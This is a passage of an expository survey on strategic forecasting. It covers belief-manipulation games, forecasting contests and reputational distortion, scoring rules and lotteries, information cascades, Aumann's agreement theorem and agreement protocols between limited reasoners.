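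In the main example, player 1 wants the state to be near +1 and player 2 wants it near −1. Each can push the state up or down, with a penalty that rises with the square of the effort. Random shocks also move the state. The players need to estimate the state to know how hard to push, though they aren't rewarded for accurate predictions.

Suppose player 1 pushes up harder than player 2 expects. Player 2's readings rise, but it can't distinguish the extra push from a random shock, so it raises its estimate of the state and pushes down harder. Player 1 has to account for this reaction when deciding how hard to push.

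Babichenko uses the term *information wedge* for the value a player gets from changing its rivals' beliefs. It appears as an extra term in the equation for the player's best action. If a player's actions can't affect what its rivals observe, the wedge is zero and the standard solution applies.

Such games raise the same regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi's types were designed to avoid. Babichenko avoids it by tracking what each player believes about the random shocks that produced everything so far, which in poker would be beliefs about how the cards were shuffled. Each player's beliefs about the others' beliefs can then be calculated from these beliefs about the shocks. The exact solution relies on normally distributed shocks, linear effects and quadratic costs.

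Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also simpler here than in the breakfast game. Because the readings are always noisy, a player who deviates from its expected strategy changes how likely different sequences of readings are, but never produces one that was previously impossible. Bayes' rule therefore always applies, and there is no need to specify what a rival should believe after an action that nobody expected.

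Babichenko solved the example numerically and found that both players do better if they share their readings. They also benefit from sharing when both want the state to be at 0, but the gain is about ten times larger when they want opposite things. In this model, the players' targets don't affect how accurately they can estimate the state, so most of the rivals' gain must come from changes in their behaviour. Babichenko interprets this part of the gain as the loss they avoid by no longer manipulating each other's beliefs.

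Sharing information equally isn't always best, though. Suppose a planner has a fixed amount of precision to divide between the players, and player 1 can push the state at a quarter of player 2's cost. The planner minimises the players' total costs by giving all the precision to player 1. The state moves closer to player 1's target, but player 2's costs fall too, because the two waste much less effort pushing against each other. Giving all the precision to player 2 is the worst choice, since player 1 then pushes hard against a well-informed opponent.

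In Babichenko's game, more precise signals improve players' estimates and also change how players act on them, because the precision of a rival's signal affects how quickly the rival responds to what it sees. In standard control problems of this type, a player can estimate the state and then apply a fixed rule to the estimate, so more precise signals improve only the estimate.

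## How do prizes and reputations distort forecasts?

A forecaster whose pay depends only on accuracy has no reason to mislead anyone. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best report is the conditional expectation of the quantity. In the earlier growth example, with a prior mean of 0, a signal of 2 and a precision of 1 for both, A reports 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, write this honest forecast as

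h(s) = [τ / (τ + ν)] s + [ν / (τ + ν)] μ

where s is the signal, τ (tau) is its precision, μ (mu) is the prior mean and ν (nu) is the precision of the prior. They compare it with what a forecaster would report when competing for a prize that goes only to the closest forecast, and when trying to look well informed. In both cases, everyone reports at the same time.

### Competing to be closest

The Wall Street Journal runs a forecasting contest twice a year and usually writes an article about the winner. Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest like this with a very large number of entrants, in which everyone whose forecast hits the true value shares the prize. A forecaster with signal s who reports c expects

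U(c | s) = q(c | s) / g(c | c)

Here q is the probability density the forecaster assigns to c being the truth, and g is the density of rivals who would also report c if it were the truth.

Suppose A's rivals all report honestly. Each gives half the weight to the prior mean of 0, so few will be right if growth turns out to be far from 0. If A moves its forecast from 1.0 to 1.1, its chance of being right falls by only 1%, because its bell curve is almost flat at the peak, while the number of rivals who would share the prize falls by 10%. A does best by moving all the way to 2, which is its raw signal with no weight on the prior. If the prior were more than about 1.6 times as precise as the signals, A would have no best response, because it could always gain by moving further out.

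The rivals have the same incentive, and once they spread out, A gains less by moving away from the centre. Ottaviani and Sørensen find a single symmetric equilibrium in which every forecast is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean. The weight on the signal is

C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν

which is always more than the honest weight and less than 1. In the example it is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so A reports 1.24.

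A reader who knows the formula can divide 1.24 by 0.62 and recover A's signal, so the exaggeration destroys no information. It also helps a reader who simply averages the forecasts, because the average of honest forecasts is too close to the prior mean and exaggeration partly corrects this. With very many forecasters in the example, the contest raises the mean squared error of each forecast from 0.50 to 0.53 but lowers that of the average from 0.25 to 0.15. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, mention a similar 2013 result by Lichtendahl and colleagues, but point out that better methods of combining forecasts beat simple averaging and can use truthful reports.

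The contest affects forecasts most when forecasters know very little. If their signals had a precision of only 0.01, honest forecasts would have a standard deviation of just 0.10, while forecasts in the contest would have a standard deviation of 0.95, nearly as large as the uncertainty about growth. Wide disagreement among competing forecasters is therefore poor evidence that they have much private information.

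### Trying to look well informed

Clients and employers often judge forecasters informally, using whatever they know once the outcome is clear. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second theory, more talented forecasters tend to receive signals closer to the truth, but nobody knows how talented a forecaster is, including the forecaster. The audience infers the forecaster's signal from the forecast, then compares that signal with the outcome. The forecaster's reputation is better when the two are closer.

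If the audience expects honesty and A reports 1, the audience will infer that A's signal was 2. But A itself expects growth of 1, so it expects its signal to look too high. It would prefer the audience to think that its signal was 1, and an honest forecaster with that signal would report 0.5. A therefore applies the honest formula twice:

d(s) = h(h(s)) = [τ / (τ + ν)]² s + {1 − [τ / (τ + ν)]²} μ

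By reporting 0.5, A cuts the expected squared gap between the inferred signal and the truth from 1.5 to 0.5.

This works only if the audience doesn't expect it. An audience that expected A to shade its forecast would infer a signal of 2 from a forecast of 0.5, so A would want to shade it further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals the signal exactly. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether its signal was above or below the prior mean. In the example, A then reports 0.56 after any positive signal and −0.56 after any negative one. These forecasts are unbiased, because they equal average growth after such signals. But they omit the signal's size, so a reader who relies on one has a mean squared error of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for an honest forecast. There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which the forecast reveals nothing about the signal.

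The audience could avoid this loss by committing in advance to judge A only by how close A's forecast is to the outcome. A would then report honestly. But this commitment is hard to keep because, once the outcome is known, the inferred signal is better evidence of A's talent than the forecast is.

The direction of the distortion can change if forecasters know how good they are. Talented forecasters give more weight to their own signals and so tend to make forecasts further from the prior mean, which means a bold forecast can be a sign of talent. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, use this to interpret Lamont's finding that older, more established forecasters make more extreme and less accurate predictions. Younger forecasters may be cautious because they don't yet know their own ability.

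Reputation can also make a forecaster copy a rival. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, two people decide in turn, and able people tend to receive similar signals. Disagreement then suggests that at least one person lacks ability, so the second copies the first regardless of their own signal. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters distort their reports even when they have no rivals.

Most professional forecasters probably care about both prizes and reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two by raising the reputational payoff to the power δ (delta), raising the contest payoff to the power 1 − δ, and multiplying the results. In the growth example, the forecaster reports honestly only if δ is exactly 0.2, exaggerates if it is lower, and shades towards the prior mean if it is higher. At δ = 1/3, the weight on the signal is 0.37, so A reports 0.73. As δ approaches 0.5, the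 weight falls to zero, and beyond that no equilibrium of this kind exists.

### Why a prize for the top score rewards extreme reports

In a prediction tournament, contestants give probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events. Organisers usually score each report with a quadratic rule, 1 − (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is *proper*, which means that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but doing so may not maximize their chance of having the highest score.

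Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a probability of 0.7. If one reports 0.70 and the other reports 0.71, the second gets the better score whenever the event happens. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 therefore raises the second forecaster's chance of winning from 50% to 70% and lowers their expected score by only 0.0001. The first could respond with 0.72, and the process ends only when both report 1. At that point, a forecaster who went back to the honest 0.7 would win just 30% of the time.

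Honest reporting can reduce a forecaster's chance of winning even when its rival holds a different belief. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.9. If both report truthfully, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reported anything above 0.9, it would win whenever the event happened, which it thinks has an 80% chance.

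Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about their score but also want to beat a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. For a simple illustration, suppose a forecaster with belief p receives its quadratic score plus a bonus w for beating its rival, and thinks the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever the outcome. A report of r then wins with probability pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), and the best report is

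r = p + w(2p − 1)/2

With w = 0.5, a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 reports 0.8, while one whose belief is 0.5 reports 0.5. A reader who knows the bonus can work back from 0.8 to 0.7. The reader can't do this at the extremes, because a forecaster with any belief above about 0.83 reports 1.

Some contestants plan their reports around their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

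### Protecting a lead

A contestant who is ahead may want to submit less extreme forecasts. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes leading a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at the University of York with a few games left. To protect the lead, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones and noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers'. The head of department, who was in second place, turned out to have been copying the bookmakers. Because the two contestants' forecasts were now nearly identical, the last few games could hardly change the order.

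MacKay concludes that contestants should have to submit all their forecasts in advance. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that this isn't always enough to make forecasters truthful, because one who knows much more than its rivals can expect to take the lead. It also disproves the common belief that enough questions will make forecasters truthful.

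Suppose two forecasters predict 100 independent events, each with one outcome that has a probability of 0.7. One forecaster knows which outcome that is. Its rival knows nothing and reports 0.5 every time. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 0.7, it wins if the likelier outcome occurs in more than 60 events, which has a probability of about 98%. If it reports 0.6 instead, it wins if that outcome occurs in more than 55 events, and its chance of winning rises to 99.9%. Its expected total score drops from 79 to 78, but it is more likely to win because it still has a large expected lead and its score varies less.

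Monroe and colleagues prove that when one forecaster is this much better informed and the events are predictable enough, no equilibrium is close to truthful, however many events there are. For example, suppose there are at least 32 events, the likelier outcome of each has a probability of 0.9, and the rivals are roughly truthful. The informed forecaster then does better by reporting 0.7 for each likelier outcome than by making any set of reports whose root-mean-square difference from the truth is 0.04 or less. With a single event and one uninformed rival, the same forecaster would instead report the likelier outcome as certain.

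### When are ordinary contests nearly truthful?

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants will report something close to their true beliefs. Each must be unsure what the other will report, and their scores must vary enough. The contestants must also be well matched, so that each puts its chance of winning between about 20% and 80%.

A proper score encourages honesty if rewards rise in proportion to the score. A prize for first place doesn't, because an extra point can decide the prize for a contestant who would otherwise just lose but doesn't help one who is already far ahead. When many other events are still uncertain, though, contestants don't know where they will stand. A slightly better score on one event then raises their chance of winning by a roughly proportional amount, so they should maximize their expected score, which means forecasting almost honestly.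 The largest distortion on any event shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of events, so halving it takes about 16 times as many events.

If one contestant is slightly better, adding events eventually makes the two poorly matched. The better contestant's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of events, while the random variation in the scores grows only with the square root of that number. After enough events, the better contestant has a reason to protect its lead.

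Contests with very many entrants have a different equilibrium. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that all forecasters share the same belief. If ten forecasters believe that an event has a probability of 0.7 and all report 1, each has a 7% chance of winning, but any one of them could raise this to 30% by reporting 0 instead. In equilibrium, seven report 1 and three report 0, and each has a 10% chance of winning. The average report then equals their shared belief of 0.7, although none of them reports that number.

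The same thing happens with several events if there are more than 2/p₀ forecasters, where p₀ is the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. An equilibrium then exists, and in every equilibrium each forecaster reports 0 or 1 for every event. As the number of forecasters grows, the share reporting each combination approaches its true probability. Readers can therefore estimate the probabilities accurately from the whole group's reports, but not from the winner's report alone, which is only a lucky guess about the outcomes.

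The near-truthfulness result requires two well-matched contestants who are uncertain about each other and face many events, while the equilibrium of zeros and ones requires shared beliefs and far more contestants than events. Since p₀ can't be more than 1/2^m for m events, the condition requires at least 2,048 contestants for ten events and more than two million for twenty.

A tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions meets neither set of conditions. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that a group of good forecasters in such a tournament would still exaggerate, because each has to beat the best score among the others. They note that this fits how winners behave in real contests, but nobody has yet worked out the equilibrium.

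### Does the best forecaster win?

Luck can decide a large tournament even if nobody misreports on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants. Each contestant's reports differed from the true probabilities by a random amount, with a typical error ranging from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst. In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually won. For example, someone with a typical error of 0.1 beat someone with an error of 0.2 in 92% of tournaments. But with all 300 contestants, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

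The best forecasters can lose a large tournament because they all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Less accurate forecasters differ from one another, and among the many who enter, a few will happen to err toward what actually occurs. For instance, if every event has a probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster gets the same score whatever happens. Someone who randomly reports 0.4 or 0.6 does worse on average but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, and a large tournament has many such people.

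The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of typical errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, better forecasters were more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. The simulations also assume that contestants' errors are independent. In practice, people who read the same news are likely to make similar mistakes, and fewer of them will gain from a lucky error. Aldous also cites evidence that top performers in one large forecasting programme stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

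### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the strictly best strategy if its rules pick the winner without any randomness. They therefore propose a lottery. Their *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism*, or ELF, gives forecaster i a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (score of i − average score of the others)

where n is the number of forecasters and scores lie between 0 and 1. These chances always add up to 1. The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the rest comes from Kilgour and Gerchak, who used it to set payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). Because a forecaster can't change the others' scores, it can improve its chances only by raising its own expected score, which a proper rule ensures it does by being honest. Risk aversion makes no difference,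 since everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize.

In the earlier example with two forecasters who both believe 0.7, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 would lower a forecaster's chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%. Reporting 1 would lower it to 45.5%.

But the lottery is bad at finding the best forecaster. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 300 would win at most one time in 150. For several independent events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This version encourages truthful reports if forecasters also treat the events as unrelated, so that learning about one doesn't change their beliefs about the others or about rivals' reports on them. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins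 approaches 1.

Lotteries can need many events to identify the better forecaster reliably. Suppose one forecaster knows that the likelier outcome of each event has a probability of 0.7, while a rival always reports 0.5. With 100 events, the informed forecaster would win the most lotteries only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% if the organisers gave the prize to the forecaster with the higher score and both reported honestly. With 1,000 events, the informed forecaster would win the most lotteries about 90% of the time. An organiser who mainly wants to identify talent may therefore prefer an ordinary contest, even if its forecasts are distorted.

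### Evidence from professional forecasters

Ottaviani and Sørensen propose a test based on the correlation between forecasts and their errors, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. An honest forecast already uses everything the forecaster knows, so it can't help predict its own error. If forecasters exaggerate, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, which makes the correlation positive. If they shade towards the prior mean, the correlation is negative. In the growth example, the theories give these values:

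| Type of reporting | A's forecast | Correlation between forecast and error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contest equilibrium | 1.24 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, audience expects honesty | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Reputation, equilibrium | 0.56 | 0 |

Forecast errors are correlated with outcomes even when forecasts are honest. Because forecasters have imperfect information, their honest forecasts are too low when growth is unusually high and too high when it is unusually low. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this pattern for herding.

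Marinovic and colleagues applied their model to 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that Business Week published from 1972 to 2004. The panel of forecasters grew from about 20 people to more than 60. The correlation between forecasts and errors was 0.41. The researchers estimated the precision of the forecasters' signals and the weight the forecasters gave them. Honest forecasters would have given their signals a weight of 0.13, but the actual weight was 0.27, a difference significant at the 1% level.

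The chapter estimates δ, the weight on reputation, at 0.0047, which is not significantly different from zero, and concludes that forecasters respond mainly to competition. This estimate may understate the importance of reputation, because the estimated signals are so noisy that, by the chapter's formula, a δ of only about 0.013 would have made the forecasts honest. The actual weight of 0.27 lies between the honest weight and the 0.32 that a pure contest would have produced, but is closer to 0.32.

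The estimates may also be less certain than they appear. The standard errors treat the forecasts as independent, but a surprise recession makes everyone's forecast too high at once, and the data cover only 33 years. Keane and Runkle argued that earlier tests overstated the evidence of bias because they did not properly account for such shared errors.

Studies of stock analysts give mixed results. According to Marinovic and colleagues, two 2006 studies, one by Chen and Jiang and one by Bernhardt and colleagues, found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information when forecasting company earnings. But Jegadeesh and Kim found in 2010 that share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus. This fits herding, because if analysts tend to stay near the consensus, investors learn more when one departs from it. Some analysts also have a career incentive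 to be optimistic, which neither theory includes. Hong and Kubik found that optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues, possibly because their employers want business from the companies the analysts cover.

A positive correlation doesn't show why forecasters exaggerate, because overconfidence would have the same effect as a contest. In the Business Week data, forecasters who reported honestly but thought their signals were 2.4 times as precise as they were would also have given those signals a weight of 0.27. Forecasters who know their own ability and want to show it off would exaggerate too. Marinovic and colleagues add that their estimate of exaggeration could be too high if forecasters start from different priors.

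A correlation of zero is also ambiguous, because it fits both honest forecasts and the vague forecasts made in the reputational equilibrium. Similar forecasts don't prove herding either, since honest forecasters with weak signals would all stay close to the shared prior.

Comparing named and anonymous surveys might show whether prizes and reputations distort forecasts, because a forecaster can't win publicity or protect its reputation with an anonymous forecast. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were more spread out than those in a survey that published names. But people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for the public, so this finding may not be evidence against the contest theory.

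In a laboratory, researchers can control both what forecasters know and how others judge them. Agency A, whose survey is right 60% of the time, may have a reason to lie when an evaluator asks what the survey showed. If H has a prior probability of 0.7 and the survey reads l, A still thinks H is 61% likely, so it will probably look better informed if it claims the survey read h. With an even prior, A has no reason to lie.

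Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran an experiment that varied the uncertainty about the state. Participants playing the forecaster were more truthful when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they often misreported even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. Participants playing the evaluator struggled to learn how forecasters behaved. They gave more credit for accurate messages when forecasters were more likely to be misreporting, although in theory they should have given less.

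## What happens when many predict in turn, or the same people predict again?

When A copies B, clients learn nothing from A's survey. In a long queue of predictors who each see all the earlier predictions, the information in almost every survey can be lost this way, even if everyone is rational and nobody wants to mislead anyone. Abhijit Banerjee worked out how this happens, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch did so independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

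### How a cascade starts

Suppose H and L are equally likely, and players predict one after another. Each player has an independent private signal with a precision of 2/3 and sees the earlier predictions but not the signals behind them. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, whatever the others do, so no player gains by influencing later players. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a player follows their own signal.

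The first player follows its signal. The second player does too, because a signal that conflicts with the first prediction leaves a tie. The first two predictions therefore reveal the first two signals.

Now suppose the first two predictions were both H and the third player holds l. Each h doubles the odds of H and the l halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2. The third player still gives H a probability of 2/3 and predicts H. It would also have predicted H with an h signal, so the fourth player learns nothing from its prediction. The fourth player is then in the same position as the third and predicts H whatever its signal, as does everyone after it, so a hundred predictions of H in a row contain no more evidence than the first two. This is an *information cascade*, a run of identical choices in which each player rationally ignores its own signal.

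If the first two predictions differ, they cancel out, and the third player is in the same position as the first. The chance of a wrong cascade can therefore be found by taking the players in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability 4/9, both have wrong signals with probability 1/9, and otherwise the process starts again. The chance that the cascade is wrong is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

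Haddadan and Gao (2026) get the same answer in *Social Learning of Ranking* by treating the lead of one prediction over the other as a random walk that stops when it reaches two. The walk stops after 3.6 predictions on average, and fewer than 2% of queues are still undecided after ten.

In the original 1992 model, players instead broke ties by tossing a coin. The table shows how often players at different positions are wrong under each rule, and how often they would be wrong if they could see all the earlier signals.

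| Position in queue | Ties follow own signal | Ties decided by coin | All signals visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3rd | 26% | 30% | 26% |
| 5th | 23% | 29% | 21% |
| 7th | 21% | 29% | 17% |
| 101st | 20% | 29% | 0.03% |

With the coin, a second player whose signal conflicts with the first prediction copies that prediction half the time. Two matching predictions are then weaker evidence, but a third player holding l still puts the probability of H at 5/9 after two predictions of H, and copies them. Cascades start sooner and are wrong more often than without the coin. After two players, the probability that a correct cascade has started is 5/9, and the probability that a wrong one has started is 2/9. So 2/7 of all cascades are wrong, compared with 1/3 of predictions based on a single signal. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a slightly overconfident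 second player, who never tosses the coin, would improve the decisions of everyone who predicts later.

Giving the first player better information can make later players less accurate. If the first player's precision is 0.7 instead of 2/3, the second player copies the first player's prediction even when their signals conflict, and so does everyone else. Later players are then wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. The first player's precision would have to exceed 0.8 for them to benefit. As an old remedy, the survey mentions the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority.

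A cascade is also easy to break, however long it has lasted. Suppose that after a hundred predictions of H, someone publishes a survey with a precision of 2/3, and the result is l. The odds of H fall from 4 to 2. The next player who holds l faces a tie and predicts L.

### When does a queue find the truth?

The queue gets stuck because no signal can do more than double or halve the odds, so a lead of two outweighs any single signal. Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied queues with more general signals in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*. They showed in an earlier version of the paper that wrong herds can arise if and only if the strength of private signals is bounded. If there is always some chance of a signal strong enough to overturn the current belief, however confident, beliefs converge to the truth.

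Bell-curve signals meet this condition. Suppose each survey produces a number centred on +1 in state H and −1 in state L, with enough noise that its sign matches the true state two thirds of the time. If earlier predictions have put the probability of H at 80%, about 12% of players get a reading negative enough to predict L when the state is L, compared with 2% when it is H. Another prediction of H is therefore weak evidence, and raises the probability of H from 80% to about 82%. If a run of predictions is wrong, a player with a strong enough signal will eventually break it, though this may take a long time. All players end up making the same prediction, which is called a *herd*, but each one continues to take its own signal into account, so there is no cascade.

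The condition assumes that all players have the same preferences. When preferences differ, Smith and Sørensen found that learning can also stop at a point where the history of actions is not decisive for anyone. Players of each type then remain split between two actions forever.

Players with weak signals could also avoid a cascade by announcing probabilities. After two h signals, the third player would say 2/3 if it held l and 8/9 if it held h, so the fourth would learn the third's signal. But a wide choice of actions isn't always enough to prevent a cascade. In Banerjee's model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and only an exact guess wins. Some players have a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. Someone who sees a predecessor choose 0.37 has a real chance of winning by also choosing 0.37 and almost none by choosing 0.371, so many players in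 a row can choose the same wrong number.

If everyone in the original queue predicted again but could still say only H or L, the second round would not help. Once a cascade on H has begun, every player would say H in the second round, whatever their signal. A second round is more useful when players state probabilities.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

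The proof starts with the set of all cases that are still possible given what is common knowledge. Because the first person's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every case in the set. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average of these posteriors, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's posterior, q₂. Both people calculate this probability from the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

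If A holds h and B holds l, a single exchange of probabilities reveals both signals, and the two agencies agree on 0.27.

People can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, four cases are equally likely, and the event in question happens in cases 1 and 4. Ann learns whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two, while Ben learns only whether it is case 4. Suppose the true case is 1. Ann's probability for the event is then 1/2, and Ben's is 1/3 because he has ruled out only case 4. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities aren't common knowledge. Ben thinks the case might be 3, and in that case Ann wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

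Ann and Ben can reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn. Ann says 1/2. Ben learns nothing from this, because she would have said it in every case. Ben then says 1/3, which publicly rules out case 4. Ann already knew it wasn't case 4, so she says 1/2 again. This time Ben learns something, because in case 3 Ann would now have known the case and said 0. He therefore rules out case 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

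### How long can a rational disagreement last?

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement when the number of possible cases is finite. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two people take turns stating their beliefs. The first four statements are all 1/4, and then both people say 3/4. Each repetition of 1/4 rules out some cases, even though the stated beliefs don't change. Two people can also repeat different numbers for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing.

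Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. An observer who has only a transcript therefore can't conclude from a long argument that either person is irrational. The argument also doesn't prove that they started from different priors. Only an infinite record could show that, according to *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022).

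### A common prior and known sources

People with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. Suppose A initially thinks H is 70% likely, B thinks it is 50% likely, and each knows the other's prior. After they exchange the same conflicting signals, A puts H at 47% and B at 27%. Further exchange would not close the gap, because neither has anything left to learn from the other.

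Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, and that this might be evidence against common priors. But he didn't think it was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

The theorem also assumes that people know what kinds of evidence the other might have. In another of Aumann's examples, two people have each privately seen some tosses of a coin and try to predict the next one. They start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. One sees three heads in four tosses and estimates the chance of heads at 2/3. The other sees one head in four and estimates it at 1/3. If they know that both saw four tosses, they can work out that there were four heads in eight, and agree on 1/2. If they don't know this, an estimate of 2/3 could also come from one head in a single toss. They can still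 reach agreement by continuing to exchange estimates, but only if they share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to see.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement* (2016) argues that people who see the same signals for a long time may not acquire a common prior if they are unsure how often each signal occurs in each state. It concludes that learning is a weaker basis for common priors than economists generally assume.

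### Agreeing without sharing everything

Even perfect agreement can leave useful information unshared. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Collaborative Prediction*. Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss and want to know whether the two results differ. Each says 1/2, whichever result they saw, so they agree immediately without learning anything about each other's toss. If they told each other what they saw, they would be certain of the answer.

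Such cases depend on an exact balance. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, illustrates this with two people who each roll a die and want to know whether the numbers match. If the dice are fair, both say 1/6 and learn nothing. If the dice are slightly loaded, so that each face has a different probability between 16.4% and 17.0%, a person's estimate reveals what they rolled. But this works only if they state the probability very precisely. If they rounded to the nearest percentage point, at least four of the six faces would lead to the same answer, 17%.

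When people tell each other only which action they prefer, they can lose most of the payoff they could have earned. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents who want the same outcome and repeatedly tell each other which action looks best. In some games, they agree at once on an action that earns at most 1/32 of the best possible payoff, even though ten bits of well-chosen communication would be enough for a perfect decision.

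The first agreement may also be temporary, so Bedaywi and colleagues define *lasting agreement* as the point at which every agent would name the same action whatever it had seen. A cascade on H fits this definition. Reaching lasting agreement can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations, even in games where a short conversation would be enough. For example, if there are about a thousand possible observations, an agent could describe the one it saw in ten bits.

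### Agreement with limited computing power

The classical results assume that people can work out everything a statement implies, which is rarely realistic. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a much weaker one. Its main example is a doctor and a predictive model that assess a long series of patients. The doctor has noticed things that are hard to encode as data, while the model has learned from far more patients. For each patient, they take turns giving a prediction until their predictions are close enough, and they later learn the outcome.

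Each party only has to be *conversation-calibrated*. For example, if the model says 0.7 in some round after the doctor has said 0.5, the outcome should average 0.7 across all such patients. A party can achieve this by tracking its past errors and correcting for them, without knowing any prior.

This is enough to limit how long they can disagree. If the outcome averages 0.7 when the doctor predicts 0.5 and the model predicts 0.7, the model's mean squared error is lower than the doctor's by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. More generally, if the two still differ by more than ε for more than a share δ of patients, each round lowers the average error by at least ε²δ. The average error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. To agree within 0.1 for 90% of patients, they need at most 1,000 rounds.

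That guarantee is loose, but it doesn't depend on how complicated the evidence is. It matches a bound that Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 for ideal Bayesians with a common prior. Suppose the parties state only their preferred treatments, and count as agreeing when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 with the same values.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that the two parties will pool what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* adds a condition on the models each party can use: whenever a model that uses both parties' data can beat a constant guess, some model that uses only one party's data must also beat it, if only slightly. Under this condition, the paper's protocol does about as well as the best model of the combined data in the chosen class. The two coin tosses violate the condition because neither result is useful without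 the other. For Bayesians with a common prior, the prediction they agree on is always at least as accurate as the best linear formula based on everything both have seen. In the coin example, that formula always predicts 1/2.

### When the speakers are rivals

An exchange of posteriors works only if people report them honestly. Di Tillio and colleagues assume honesty because the people in their model don't compete. A false report would also make the other person's later replies less useful.

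Competition can remove the reason for honesty. Suppose A and B privately tell each other their probabilities and then announce their forecasts simultaneously, with a lone reward and lone penalty of 2. If B is honest, A always makes the same forecast as B, and each has an expected payoff of 0.6. But if A trusted B, B could claim l when it held h. A would then forecast L whatever its own survey showed, while B would forecast H and have an expected payoff of 1.2.

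B loses nothing by making a false statement in private, unlike a leader who makes a false public forecast. A should therefore ignore what B says and rely on its own survey, which lowers A's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0 and raises B's from 0.6 to 0.8.

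## Do people learn correctly from predictions they can see?

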